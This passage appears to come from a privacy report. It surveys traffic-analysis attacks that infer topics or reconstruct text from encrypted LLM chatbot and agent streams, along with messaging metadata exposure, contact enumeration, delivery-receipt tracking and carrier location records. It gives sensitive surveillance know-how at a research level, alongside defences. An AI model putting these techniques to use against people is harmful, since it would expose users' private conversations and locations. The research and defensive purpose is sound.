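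The choice of questions also made the task easier. The 100 versions are all more or less the same question, so the answers probably resemble one another, while the background questions range from rainbows to coding bootcamps. The experiment provides little evidence on whether a classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion.

McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projection should be read conservatively. They also argue that a real observer could do better than they did by collecting more data and watching the same user repeatedly. Their classifiers kept improving as the training set grew in a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, which supports the point about data.

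Repeated observation matters particularly at a hub, where the operator can observe the same subscriber for months. Suppose one subscriber in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, and the classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. After one alarm, the chance that the flagged subscriber regularly asks about the topic is about 1%. It rises to 47% if two out of two conversations trigger alarms, and to 99% if three out of three do. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they often won't be. An accounting student who keeps asking about financial regulation could set off the same false alarm every time.

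Prior suspicion has a similar effect. If an investigator has reason to think that one in ten of a suspect's conversations concerns the topic, 91% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Traffic analysis therefore works much better for confirming a suspicion about a particular person than for searching a whole population.

### Reconstructing the conversation

NetEcho, a system that Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2025, tries to recover the text itself. The observer first uses the same application as the victim and stores conversations along with their traffic traces. NetEcho finds the stored traces most like the victim's and has a language model draft an answer on the same subject whose tokens fit the observed lengths. Another model guesses the question. NetEcho then sends that guess to the application, compares the new trace with the victim's, and uses the closer matches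 as examples in the next round.

In tests on medical and legal questions, NetEcho succeeded for 95% of 1,200 conversations, using about $55 in fees and several days of computing. But a reconstruction needed to be only 50% similar to the original to count as a success. The medical questions followed a fixed structure, and the stored examples that NetEcho retrieved were already about 69% similar to the victim's conversation, averaged over the three measures used. Much of the 95% figure therefore reflects how similar the conversations already were.

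A better indication is how much closer the reconstruction came to the original than the retrieved examples did, character by character. For legal answers from DeepSeek's web chatbot, similarity rose from 42% to 90%. For GPT-4o's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in small groups, it rose only to 49%. An observer can evidently recover a good deal of an answer when the service sends every token separately and the observer knows the application well.

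The tests also covered only ten subjects in each field. When Zhang and colleagues extended the legal set to 100 subjects, at a cost of $1,000, they still passed the 50% threshold for 88% to 98% of conversations, depending on the set-up. Nobody has shown comparable results for a general chatbot, which is a much harder target than a specialised medical or legal assistant because its users might ask about anything.

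### Recognising agents and the people who use them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as web search or code execution. Agents produce more varied traffic than plain conversation does. An image agent's traffic, for example, consists of a short description, a pause while the agent makes the picture, and then a large transfer.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) presents AgentPrint, a classifier that exploits these patterns. It counts packets and bytes in short time slices. In a closed-world test with 50 agents, it identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866. In open-world tests that included unfamiliar agents, the median F1 score for the original 50 stayed above 0.80.

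The agents that someone uses can also reveal something about their work. AgentPrint ranks 12 groups of occupations by how well they match a person's agents. For simulated users in occupations with a lot of scope for AI, the right group was in the top three 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all 923 occupations in the dataset, the figure was 58.9%. It was 69.1% for 49 real people, but that result was based on their preferences among agents, not on weeks of intercepted traffic, so it is better evidence that agent use reveals occupation than that a carrier could work it out.

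AgentPrint also assumes that the observer knows which traffic belongs to the agent service. That is realistic for a service like ChatGPT, whose network addresses stayed the same for hours during the study. Without that knowledge, behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looked for agents on a Windows computer. Two rules based only on running processes and their connections wrongly flagged every look-alike program that was connected to an ordinary service.

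### How far the 2026 benchmark can be trusted

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues released the largest public collection of such traces as a benchmark. It contains 60,000 conversations with ten language models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together on a task. Classifiers tested on it had to identify the model, the category of the user's prompt (such as code generation or summarisation) or the agents' task. The paper's abstract gives higher figures than its detailed results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

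| What the observer tries to identify | Choices | Random guess | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Category of prompt | 6 | 17% | 76.7% | 65–67% |
| Task of a group of agents | 10 | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85–86% |

All of these are closed-world results. The 60,000 conversations come from only 60 prompts, each put to every model 100 times, so they contain far less variety than 60,000 different prompts would produce. Pouryousef and colleagues tested the classifiers on prompts that were not in the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. However, they ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic right beside the program using it. A carrier would see traffic from much larger commercial models after it had crossed a busy network.

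Some of the accuracy in identifying models may come from quirks of the server software. The smallest burst in a response was almost the same size every time for a given model, and there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that fixed records in the software could cause this. If so, a routine update might remove the pattern.

Accuracy fell when conditions changed. Adding instructions before and after the user's prompt reduced accuracy at identifying models from 93.2% to 69.5%. For groups of agents, accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on agents that reported to a central planner and tested on agents that communicated directly, or the reverse. Both results were still far better than guessing. Partial access to the traffic reduced accuracy less. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified the group's task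 in 67% to 78% of cases.

Of the three inferences, identifying the model is the most accurate but the least sensitive, since the server's address often reveals the service anyway. A prompt's category reveals more about the user. An observer who picks the right one of six broad categories two times out of three learns something about how a person uses a chatbot, but not what they asked.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

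A service can disguise its traffic by padding each message with meaningless data of random length, batching several tokens into one message, or sending dummy packets, sometimes called cover traffic, among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o-mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. The scores in the table are again areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Defence | What it disguises | Main cost | Score without and with the defence |
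|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Token lengths | Some extra data and a changed message format | 97.5% → 92.9% |
| Batching, five tokens at a time | Individual lengths and intervals | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | Lengths and timing | Two to three times as much traffic | 98.1% → 93.3% |

Even reductions this small matter when the topic is rare. At a recall of 10%, undefended services that scored around 93% or lower had a projected precision of at most 4%. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. That is plausible for searches of a whole population, though the same small background sample limits the evidence, and it is less reassuring for someone under individual suspicion.

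Batching works better for most other models. In simulations, groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk, but services that already batched their output varied widely in how vulnerable they were. Alibaba's Qwen models sent 4.4 tokens at a time on average and still had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and its projected precision never exceeded 0.4%. Groups that large make the text arrive in paragraphs, which removes much of the benefit of streaming.

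Dummy packets help only in large numbers. When Zhang and colleagues simulated them for legal questions to DeepSeek's API, adding 20% more packets left the classifier's accuracy at about 94%. Adding 50% reduced it to 24%, and doubling the number of packets reduced it to 12%, close to the accuracy of guessing randomly among ten topics.

Several large providers now have defences. Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after researchers had reconstructed answers from token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October. Others declined or never replied. All the Whisper Leak measurements of live services predate those fixes. The NetEcho survey found that the web chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined batching with padding, while DeepSeek's had neither.

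A provider's padding doesn't necessarily reach the user. Suppose a clinic builds an assistant on an API that pads its messages. The clinic's server removes the padding when it decrypts them, and the clinic's web page may then stream the answer to the patient one token at a time. The patient's carrier sees that unpadded stream. Zhang and colleagues found that popular toolkits for building such pages didn't support padding, so a small company would have to write its own.

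Padding also doesn't hide the pattern in which tokens arrive. A classifier using only the number of tokens that arrived together identified the topic of questions to DeepSeek's API 73% of the time for medicine and 54% for law. The same information was useless for GPT-4o, where the results were 10% to 11%. The difference probably comes from how the two services generate and group tokens, so padding may be enough for one provider but not another.

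Agents are harder to disguise because their pauses reflect real work, such as running a search or a piece of code. Even after Pouryousef and colleagues discarded every size-related feature, their classifier recognised a group's task in 54% to 59% of cases, against 10% by chance.

Sending packets of one size at a constant rate would hide nearly all of this. An observer would learn little more than that a connection was open and for how long. But the service would have to send filler when it had no data and delay data when it had too much, so providers favour weaker defences. One option with less overhead is to deliver each answer whole instead of streaming it, though the answer's total size would still reveal something about the prompt. In the 2026 benchmark, the size of the response alone was enough to identify the category of the prompt 37% of the time, compared with 67% for the full pattern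 of the response and 17% for a random guess.

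## What a messaging service sees when messages are end-to-end encrypted

A messaging service that uses end-to-end encryption can't read the messages it carries, but it has to know where to deliver them. It sees the recipient's account, the time and the approximate size of each message, and usually the sender's account and network address too. How much of this a service keeps depends little on its encryption. WhatsApp and Signal both use the Signal protocol, yet WhatsApp can give the authorities far more information about a user than Signal can.

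### One message from phone to phone

Suppose Alice writes to Bob for the first time. Her app needs Bob's public keys, but his phone may be switched off, so the app requests them from the service's key directory, a server that stores public keys for every registered device. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the three kinds of key that WhatsApp stores. The identity key is meant to stay the same for as long as the device is in use. The phone replaces its signed prekey every month. It also uploads a stock of one-time prekeys, each used for one new conversation. From Alice's request for these keys, the service can infer that she is probably about to write to Bob.

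Her phone then combines several Diffie–Hellman exchanges. Let *a* and *b* be the secret halves of Alice's and Bob's identity keys, *s* and *o* the secret halves of Bob's signed and one-time prekeys, and *e* a number that Alice's phone has just picked. In the notation used above for TLS, her phone computes *g*<sup>*as*</sup>, *g*<sup>*eb*</sup>, *g*<sup>*es*</sup> and *g*<sup>*eo*</sup> and uses a function to turn all four into one session key. The first two values tie the key to both people's identities, and the last two make it new for this conversation. When Bob's phone comes online, it computes the same four values from its own secrets and the public values that came with the message, while the service sees only the public values.

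From then on, the phones derive a new key for every message, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and delete the old keys. This provides forward secrecy, as in TLS 1.3. The first messages of a conversation have weaker protection if Bob's stock of one-time prekeys has run out. Gegenhuber and colleagues found no one-time prekey for 0.8 percent of main devices and 13 percent of companion devices, such as laptops, which people leave switched off for longer.

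Alice's phone sends the ciphertext to the service, which holds it until Bob's phone connects. If Bob also uses a laptop, her phone encrypts a separate copy for it, so the service and Alice's app both know how many devices he has. Message length reveals little on Signal. Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues examined the Android app's code for their 2021 conference paper, *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender*, and found that the app pads everything to a multiple of 160 bytes before encryption. A short text is therefore the same length as a receipt or a typing notification.

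If Bob's app isn't running, the service wakes it with a push notification sent through Apple or Google. Signal's notifications contain no message text, so the app fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it on the phone. Apple or Google can still record which device received a notification, for which app and when, and can connect the device to an account with a name and payment details. In December 2023, US Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that governments had been demanding these records from both companies.

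| Step | What the service handles | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Phone number and device keys | Who has an account, and on how many devices |
| Finding contacts | Numbers from the address book | The user's contacts, unless the service hides them from itself |
| Fetching keys | A request for Bob's keys | That someone, usually identifiable as Alice, may be about to write to him |
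| Relaying the message | Ciphertext addressed to Bob | Recipient, time, size, the sender's IP address, and usually the sender's account |
| Relaying a group message | Copies for every member | The group's membership, or at least which accounts receive messages together |
| Delivery | An automatic receipt from Bob's device | When the device was online |

### What Signal and WhatsApp keep

Signal publishes many of the legal demands it receives, along with its answers. In March 2026, Signal (2026) released its response to a subpoena from a grand jury in Washington, D.C., which had requested only the times when accounts for 37 phone numbers were created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account. For another 24, Signal had nothing from the period the subpoena covered, probably because it keeps only the latest connection time and these users had connected again since. It supplied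 the requested times for the remaining six.

That is consistent with Signal's answer to its first published subpoena, in 2016, when Signal said it stored nothing about a user's contacts or groups. Signal's index of these cases, *Government Requests*, lists another subpoena from the Washington court about seven months after the March publication. Answers to a grand jury are better evidence than a privacy policy, because a false answer can be a crime. But they only show what Signal had already stored, and a court might also try to make a service start recording.

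WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* for Europe states that the company links groups, communities and broadcast lists to a user's account. WhatsApp also collects information about people who contact the user but are not in the user's address book, and about who has blocked whom. Profile pictures, "about" texts and the names and descriptions of groups are not end-to-end encrypted, and WhatsApp acknowledges that it can see them.

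The data authorities can get depends on the type of order. Under WhatsApp's *Guide for Law Enforcement*, a US subpoena can produce a user's name, start date, last-seen date, IP address and email address, where WhatsApp has them. A court order can add records such as the numbers a user has blocked. The Daily Dot, reporting on an earlier Signal subpoena, also listed the address book and profile photos among the data WhatsApp could provide.

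WhatsApp says it doesn't ordinarily keep logs of delivered messages, but it can supply contact records from the date of an order onwards. A spokesperson confirmed in ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* that WhatsApp complies with valid orders to report in real time whom a person is messaging. These records can identify a journalist's source even though they don't include the content of the messages.

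| Record | Signal | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Account creation and last connection | Yes | Yes |
| Address book | No | Yes, if the user uploads it |
| Groups | End-to-end encrypted | Linked to the account, with readable names and descriptions |
| Profile picture | End-to-end encrypted | Readable |
| Who messages whom | Not stored | Available in real time under a court order |

### Finding contacts without collecting address books

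A messaging app has to find out which of a new user's contacts already use the service. The simplest method is to upload every phone number in the address book. Replacing each number with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint, hardly helps, because phone numbers are so short. Gegenhuber and colleagues count about 63 billion plausible mobile numbers worldwide, and one good graphics card can hash them all within a minute.

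Signal's private contact discovery uses an enclave, a protected area of a server's processor whose memory the operator can't read. The phone first checks a hardware-signed statement of which program the enclave is running. It then encrypts the user's contacts' phone numbers and sends them to the enclave, which compares them with the list of registered users and returns the matches. The program also arranges its memory accesses so that Signal can't infer the matches by observing which parts of the list are read. This protection depends on the processor working as its manufacturer claims. Private set intersection, a purely cryptographic method, avoids that dependence but is hard to run with billions of accounts.

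Neither method stops an outsider from looking up one number after another. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the University of Vienna team tested this on WhatsApp by checking all 63 billion candidate numbers from a single university server, which WhatsApp didn't block. They found 3.5 billion accounts. Their five sessions could each check 7,000 numbers a second, or about 126 million an hour combined, enough to check every candidate number in about three weeks.

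For each account, the researchers could also retrieve the public keys, the number of devices, and any public picture and "about" text. About 57 percent of accounts had a public picture. They downloaded 77 million pictures from accounts with North American numbers and detected faces in two thirds of a sample of 500,000. Someone with such a collection could build a directory that looks up phone numbers by face.

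Even the keys revealed which operating system a person used, because Android phones and iPhones numbered their prekeys differently. On Android, the numbering also gave the approximate age of the installation, because the number of the signed prekey goes up by one every month. WhatsApp was banned in China and Myanmar during the study, but the team found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese phone numbers and 1.6 million with Myanmar numbers. For those users, having an account may be more dangerous than anything in their profiles.

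The researchers had warned Meta, WhatsApp's owner, about missing rate limits in September 2024. When they reported in April 2025 that they had enumerated accounts on a large scale, Meta closed the report as "not applicable". It responded substantively on 30 August 2025, five days before the planned publication. WhatsApp then limited how many different accounts one user can look up over time, and the researchers confirmed in early October that the limits worked. WhatsApp described the data as basic public information and stressed that messages had remained secure. The messages were secure, but a searchable list of 3.5 billion accounts is much more useful to a stalker or a state than a single public profile.

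### Hiding the sender, and how replies give the sender away

Signal also tries to avoid learning who sent a message. With its sealed sender feature, Alice's app puts her identity inside the ciphertext and delivers the message without logging in to her account. The server sees that the message is for Bob but not who sent it. To limit spam, her app has to present a token derived from Bob's profile key, which he shares with his contacts. The server still sees the IP address the message came from, so Alice also needs a VPN or Tor to be anonymous to Signal.

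Martiny and colleagues showed that a VPN or Tor isn't enough to hide who is messaging whom once two people exchange several messages. When Alice messages Bob, his phone automatically returns a delivery receipt, which produces the second tick on her screen. The median delay in the researchers' measurements was 1.48 seconds. Signal users can't switch these receipts off. The receipt also uses sealed sender, but it is addressed to Alice. The server therefore sees a message to Bob and, a second or two later, one to Alice among many to other people.

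One such coincidence proves nothing, so the operator would have to tally many of them. It would give a point to every user who receives something just after Bob does, and take a point from every user who receives something in a randomly chosen period of the same length. Popular users appear in both kinds of period, so their points cancel out, while Alice's keep adding up. This is a statistical disclosure attack, which researchers first developed against anonymity networks.

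It works quickly because few bystanders appear more than once. Suppose a million users receive 800 messages a second, so each bystander has a 0.0008 chance of receiving one in any given second. About 800 bystanders will appear in the second after Bob receives his first message. On average, only 0.64 of them will also appear after his second, and 0.0005 after his third as well. In simulations by Martiny and colleagues, many of the background messages belonged to continuing conversations, but Alice still stood out within five messages when she was the only person writing to Bob. When six people were writing to him, identifying them all took about 60 periods in the worst case, and half of those periods followed a message to Bob.

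The paper also proves a lower limit on the chance of success. Let *m* be the number of users, *t* the probability that Alice receives something just after Bob does, and *r* the probability that she receives something in a random period. After *n* periods of each kind, Alice ranks above everyone who isn't writing to Bob with a probability of at least

1 − *m*/*c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *c* = exp((*t* − *r*)²/4).

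If *t* is 1, *r* is nearly 0 and the service has a million users, 74 periods of each kind guarantee 99 percent. With ten million users, it takes 83. The guarantee is much more conservative than the simulations, but it shows that having more users adds little protection. Delaying the receipts doesn't add much either. In a simulation with 500,000 users, a delay of an hour only raised the number of messages needed to about 60.

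Martiny and colleagues had no access to Signal's traffic, so the exact numbers depend on how well their simulated users resemble real ones. They don't believe Signal carries out the attack. It requires an operator that records deliveries as they happen, which Signal says it doesn't do, in which case a subpoena for old records would produce nothing to analyse. Sealed sender protects people fairly well against later demands for data, but poorly against a service that starts recording deliveries, whether by choice or because it has to. *No safety in numbers* (Brigham and Hopper, 2023) extended the attack from pairs to whole groups.

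The proposed fix gives Alice a temporary address. Her app creates a new key pair, uses it to open an anonymous mailbox on the server, and tells Bob the mailbox's identifier inside her first sealed message. Bob's replies and receipts then go to the mailbox, which the server can't connect to her account. If Bob opens one too, the server could try to identify him only once, when he switches to it. To stop people from opening millions of mailboxes, the service would issue each user a daily supply of credentials that it can verify without learning whose they are. Martiny and colleagues estimated that the credential scheme would cost about $40 a month for ten million mailboxes a day. Signal acknowledged their report, but its apps were still returning receipts automatically in 2025.

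### What receipts reveal to strangers

Other users can exploit delivery receipts as well. *Careless Whisper* (Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues, 2024) found that WhatsApp and Signal send delivery receipts even for certain messages that the recipient's app never displays. A stranger who knew only a phone number could therefore measure how fast each of the person's devices responded, as often as once a second, without the person noticing. Threema, a Swiss messenger that the team also tested, sent no receipts for undisplayed messages.

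On an iPhone, WhatsApp took about two seconds to respond with the screen off, one second with it on, and a third of a second with the app open. Android phones showed similar patterns that varied by model. The team also tracked one of its own members for an evening outside the laboratory. The receipts showed his home computer going offline at 19:28, his phone switching from Wi-Fi to the mobile network and rejoining Wi-Fi at 19:45, and his work laptop coming online soon after. He described his movements to the team afterwards, so the trial is better evidence that such changes are visible than that a stranger could interpret them all correctly. Large silent messages sent through WhatsApp could also drain a phone's battery by 14 to 18 percent an hour.

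The researchers reported these findings to both services in September 2024. Nearly a year later, Meta had only forwarded the report to its engineers, although a related leak in the Firefox version of WhatsApp had apparently disappeared. Signal never replied. Heise's *WhatsApp and Signal* reported that software for tracking people this way was available and that the weakness was still exploitable in December 2025. According to a statement quoted there, Signal users can prevent others from finding them by phone number, so that only people who know their username can message them.

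The apps could counter these attacks without affecting ordinary conversations by ignoring messages that refer to something that doesn't exist, withholding receipts from strangers or adding a few seconds of random delay. The delay would make the measurements of screen use less precise, but it wouldn't do much against the counting attack, which requires only knowing who receives something and roughly when.

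### Where the text gets out

Message content can leave the encrypted channel without anyone breaking the encryption, probably most often through cloud backups. WhatsApp lets users back up their chats to Google's or Apple's cloud, but the backup is end-to-end encrypted only if the user turns that on. With Apple's standard settings, an iCloud backup includes the key to the user's synchronised iMessages, so Apple can hand those messages over. Even if a user switches off their own backups, the other person's backup may contain the same conversation.

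Bob's phone also holds the conversation in plain text, which can be hard to delete. In April 2026, Apple fixed a fault that had kept notifications on iPhones after they should have disappeared. Privacy Guides' *Apple Releases Patch for the Signal Notification Issue* (2026) describes how the FBI had read Signal messages from a defendant's notifications, even though the Signal app was no longer on the phone. The app had decrypted the messages and the operating system had kept the notifications that displayed them, so Signal's servers were not involved.

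Users also disclose messages to the service. When someone reports a contact to WhatsApp, the app sends the company the last five messages from that contact in readable form for moderators to review. An AI feature that summarises a chat also needs the chat's readable text, wherever the model runs.

A more serious allegation is that the company can read every message. Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reported in January that US Commerce Department agents had examined former contractors' claims that staff had "unfettered" access to WhatsApp messages. The article reports no finding, and Meta maintains that the chats are private. Messages that users report could explain why some staff see some chats, but unrestricted access would require the app to send out keys or message text, or the key directory to supply false keys.

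### False keys and key transparency

A service that runs the key directory can give users false keys. If it gives Alice its own public key in place of Bob's, and gives Bob its own in place of Alice's, it can read every message that passes between them, much as the interceptor at jabber.ru did. Less conspicuously, it can add an extra device to Bob's account, and Alice's app will then send that device a copy of every message she sends Bob.

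Users can detect a false key by comparing a code, which Signal calls a safety number, in person or over another channel, though few do. The apps can also warn users when a contact's key changes, but keys change whenever someone sets up a new phone, so most people learn to ignore the warnings.

Key transparency automates the comparison. The service hashes each entry in the directory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so the root commits the service to one version of the directory. When Alice's app fetches Bob's key, it also receives the hashes along the path from his entry to the root. It can use them to recompute the root and check that the key is in the directory. For four billion entries, the path has 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

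Bob's phone looks up his own entry in the same way. If the service has inserted a false key for Alice to use, Bob's phone will find a key it never created. The service could try to hide this by showing Alice and Bob different directories, but these would have different roots. Outside auditors therefore check that each new root follows from the last one and that there is only one sequence of them. Certificate Transparency does much the same for websites, except that anyone can read its logs. A public list of phone numbers would let anyone collect them, so messaging services scramble the entries and show an app only the ones it requests.

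WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023, and Cloudflare has audited its directory since 2024. Apple added it to iMessage at the end of 2023 for users who turn on Contact Key Verification, and Meta extended it to Messenger in late 2025. Signal has published code for a key transparency server and still offers safety numbers. Like Certificate Transparency, these systems expose a false key only after the service has issued it, which may be too late to protect the first few messages.

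They also rely on the service's own app to do the checking. A modified version could skip the check or copy the text before encrypting it, and a key directory would not reveal either change. Signal publishes its source code and lets others confirm that the Android app it distributes was built from that code. Martiny and colleagues assume that this prevents Signal from giving a targeted user a different version. WhatsApp's app is closed-source, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

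## What a telecom carrier sees of calls, texts, data and location

A carrier can listen to ordinary phone calls and read ordinary text messages. When a customer uses an encrypted app instead, the carrier sees only a data session. Either way it knows roughly where the phone is, because it has to reach the phone through a particular cell, the area that one antenna serves.

### How a phone gives away its position

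When Alice switches on her phone, it looks for the cell with the best signal and registers with the network. It uses a secret key on its SIM card to prove that it belongs to a subscriber, and the carrier records in its subscriber database which part of the network serves her. Carriers group cells into tracking areas, and an idle phone reports only when it enters a new area or a timer runs out. Between reports, the carrier knows the phone's area but not its cell. The next registration overwrites the database entry, though a signalling log may keep a record of the old one.

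If Bob then rings Alice, her carrier pages the phone. Cells across the tracking area broadcast the phone's temporary identifier, and the phone responds through one of them. The log links the phone to that cell even if Alice doesn't pick up. If she takes the call on a train, her phone keeps measuring the neighbouring cells, and the network hands the call over to a better one before the signal fades, adding a log entry for each handover.

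Most of these logs are short-lived. The lasting record comes from billing. SWGDE's *Recommendations for Historical Cell Site Analysis* (2025), guidance from a US working group on digital evidence, defines a call detail record as the information a carrier typically needs to bill a subscriber. The record of Bob's call might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
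| Event | Voice call, incoming | Texts and data sessions have their own records |
| Calling number | 202-555-0178 | Bob's number |
| Called number | 202-555-0143 | Alice's number |
| Start | 2026-10-05 16:14:09 UTC | 12:14 p.m. in Washington |
| Duration | 252 seconds | 4 minutes 12 seconds |
| Subscriber identity | 001-01-0123456789 | The permanent number on Alice's SIM card |
| Device identity | 00-000000-123456-0 | The handset's serial number, which stays the same if she changes the SIM |
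| First cell | Site 4417, sector 2, 120° | She answered near this site, on its south-eastern side |
| Last cell | Site 4420, sector 1, 0° | She hung up north of another site |

A separate list gives the coordinates of each site. Formats differ between carriers. Some record times in UTC and others in the local time of the phone or the switching equipment, so a reader who doesn't check the time zone can place a phone in a cell at the wrong hour. If Bob uses another carrier, Alice's carrier has his number but not his cell.

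### Calls and texts the carrier can read

Mobile networks encrypt the radio link, which stops someone nearby with a receiver from listening in. The carrier holds the keys and decrypts calls in its own equipment, so it can listen to them. The carrier's message centre stores texts (SMS) in readable form until the recipient's phone is reachable.

Carriers don't routinely record calls, and they keep few texts. An FBI guide for investigators (2019) lists no stored SMS content at T-Mobile, none at AT&T except for customers of its own messaging app, and retention periods of 3 to 10 days at Verizon. Carriers have to store voicemail so that customers can listen to it.

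Many countries require carriers to build in lawful interception, so that the authorities can receive a particular customer's communications as they happen. In the United States, some orders cover only the numbers in contact with the target and, with the right legal authority, the cells the phone uses. A wiretap order also covers what people say and write. To carry out these orders, a carrier needs systems that can copy calls and must know whose calls to copy.

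### Apps and mobile data

If Alice calls Bob through WhatsApp or Signal, her carrier logs a data session instead of a call. According to SWGDE, that record can include the date and time, the bytes sent in each direction, IP information and sometimes a location. The carrier can often tell from the IP addresses which service she used. Some apps connect the two phones directly during a call, and the carrier then also sees the IP address of Bob's connection. A call produces a steady flow of packets in both directions, unlike an exchange of texts, so the carrier may be able to infer that there was a call and how long it lasted.

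Ordinary browsing produces the same kind of session record, and without ECH and encrypted DNS the carrier can also record the names of the sites. According to the FBI guide, AT&T kept web-browsing records for a year, Verizon kept them for 187 days and T-Mobile kept none.

### RCS, the successor to SMS

Rich Communication Services (RCS) replaces SMS in the phone's standard messaging app and sends messages over the data connection. The carrier, or a company such as Google acting for it, runs the servers. Messages between Google Messages users were already end-to-end encrypted, but those between an iPhone and an Android phone were protected only in transit, so whoever ran the servers could read them.

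On 11 May 2026, a beta rollout began that makes RCS messages between iPhones and Android phones unreadable to carriers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *End‑to‑End Encrypted RCS Messaging Arrives Across iPhone and Android*. The messages are encrypted with Messaging Layer Security, an IETF protocol. The iPhone needs iOS 26.5, the Android phone needs the latest Google Messages, and the carrier has to support the feature. Encryption is on by default, and a lock icon marks encrypted conversations.

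Droid Life's *Apple Finally Adds RCS End-to-End Encryption With Android* (2026) lists 24 US carriers and brands that supported end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging between iPhone and Android at launch, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, welcomed the change for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had campaigned for it. Three Japanese carriers had added support by September, according to ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026).

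RCS coverage is still uneven. Information Age's *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS* (2026) reports that when Telstra introduced RCS in Australia, customers of its two main rivals did not get it. A phone that can't use RCS typically falls back to SMS, which the carrier can read. Encryption also makes it harder for carriers to filter out fraudulent texts by their content. Even with encryption, whoever runs the RCS servers handles the sender, recipient and time of each message, as any messaging service does.

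### What 5G hides over the air

Every SIM has a permanent subscriber identity. In 4G networks a phone may send it unencrypted, and a fake base station with a strong signal can make nearby phones do so. Someone who collects these identities in several places can track a person from one place to another.

*Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes an optional defence in 5G. The SIM holds the carrier's public key. When the phone registers, it combines that key with a fresh secret, much as in TLS's Diffie–Hellman exchange, and uses the result to encrypt the subscriber's number. Only the carrier can recover the number. Because the phone's secret is new each time, an eavesdropper sees a different string at every registration.

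The country and network codes stay readable so that a foreign network knows where to send the request, so a lone visitor from a small foreign carrier may still stand out. The carrier also has to switch the feature on, both in its network and on the SIM, and avoid the "null" setting, which leaves the number unencrypted. Bartock and colleagues confirmed on a test network that the number was readable with that setting. Phones connecting to a 4G network don't have this protection.

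After registration, the phone uses temporary identities. According to NIST, 5G is the first generation whose standards explicitly define when the network must replace them. These measures protect Alice from people nearby with radio equipment. Her carrier has the decryption key and assigns the temporary identities, so it always knows which subscriber is which.

### How precisely a carrier can locate a phone

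Most sites have three antennas, each covering a sector of about 120 degrees. The FBI guide's rule of thumb is that a sector reaches 70 percent of the distance to the next site. That gives a sector an area of about half a square kilometre when sites are 1 kilometre apart, and about 51 square kilometres when they are 10 kilometres apart. Actual coverage is irregular, and SWGDE warns that cell and sector records can't place a phone at a particular address or junction.

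Timing measurements narrow down the phone's location. Phones at different distances have to transmit at different moments for their signals to arrive in order, so the cell measures each phone's delay and sends it a correction, called the timing advance, that sets how much earlier it transmits. In 4G, one step of timing advance is about 0.52 millionths of a second. A radio signal travels 156 metres in that time, and because the delay includes the journey in both directions, each step represents 78 metres of distance from the site. SWGDE's *Technical Notes on the Use of Timing Advance Records*, a draft from June 2025, gives an example in which the phone was in distance band 7, between 546 and 625 metres from the site. Across a 120-degree sector, that is a curved strip of about 0.1 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the sector in the dense network above. Two such strips from different sites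 can overlap in a much smaller area.

| Method | What the carrier gets | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cell and sector | A wedge-shaped area | About 0.5 km² with sites 1 km apart, 51 km² with sites 10 km apart |
| Timing, 2G | A curved strip | 550 m wide |
| Timing, 4G | A curved strip | 78 m wide |
| Timing, 5G | A curved strip | 78 m to 9 m wide, depending on the network's settings |
| US emergency call | Coordinates or a street address | Within 50 m for 80 percent of calls, where coordinates are used |
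| Wi-Fi calling | The internet address of the connection | Often only a town |

In cities, timing is less accurate than the width of a strip suggests, because signals that bounce off buildings take longer to arrive and make the phone seem farther away than it is. Some carriers also calculate the phone's coordinates, but SWGDE advises caution with these because the carriers haven't published their methods and outsiders can't check them.

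The emergency-call figure is a legal requirement. The FCC (2011), the US telecom regulator, described an older standard for methods that rely on the network alone, which required accuracy within 100 metres for 67 percent of calls and 300 metres for 90 percent. The FCC's 2015 rules required a usable street address or a position within 50 metres for a share of wireless emergency calls that rose to 80 percent within six years. *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (FCC, 2020) added a height target of within 3 metres, about one storey, for 80 percent of indoor calls from capable handsets. Phones often meet such targets with their own satellite and Wi-Fi readings, so the figures show what a carrier can obtain for a particular call and are a poor guide to its routine records. Police can similarly ask for a phone's live coordinates, which carriers don't normally keep.

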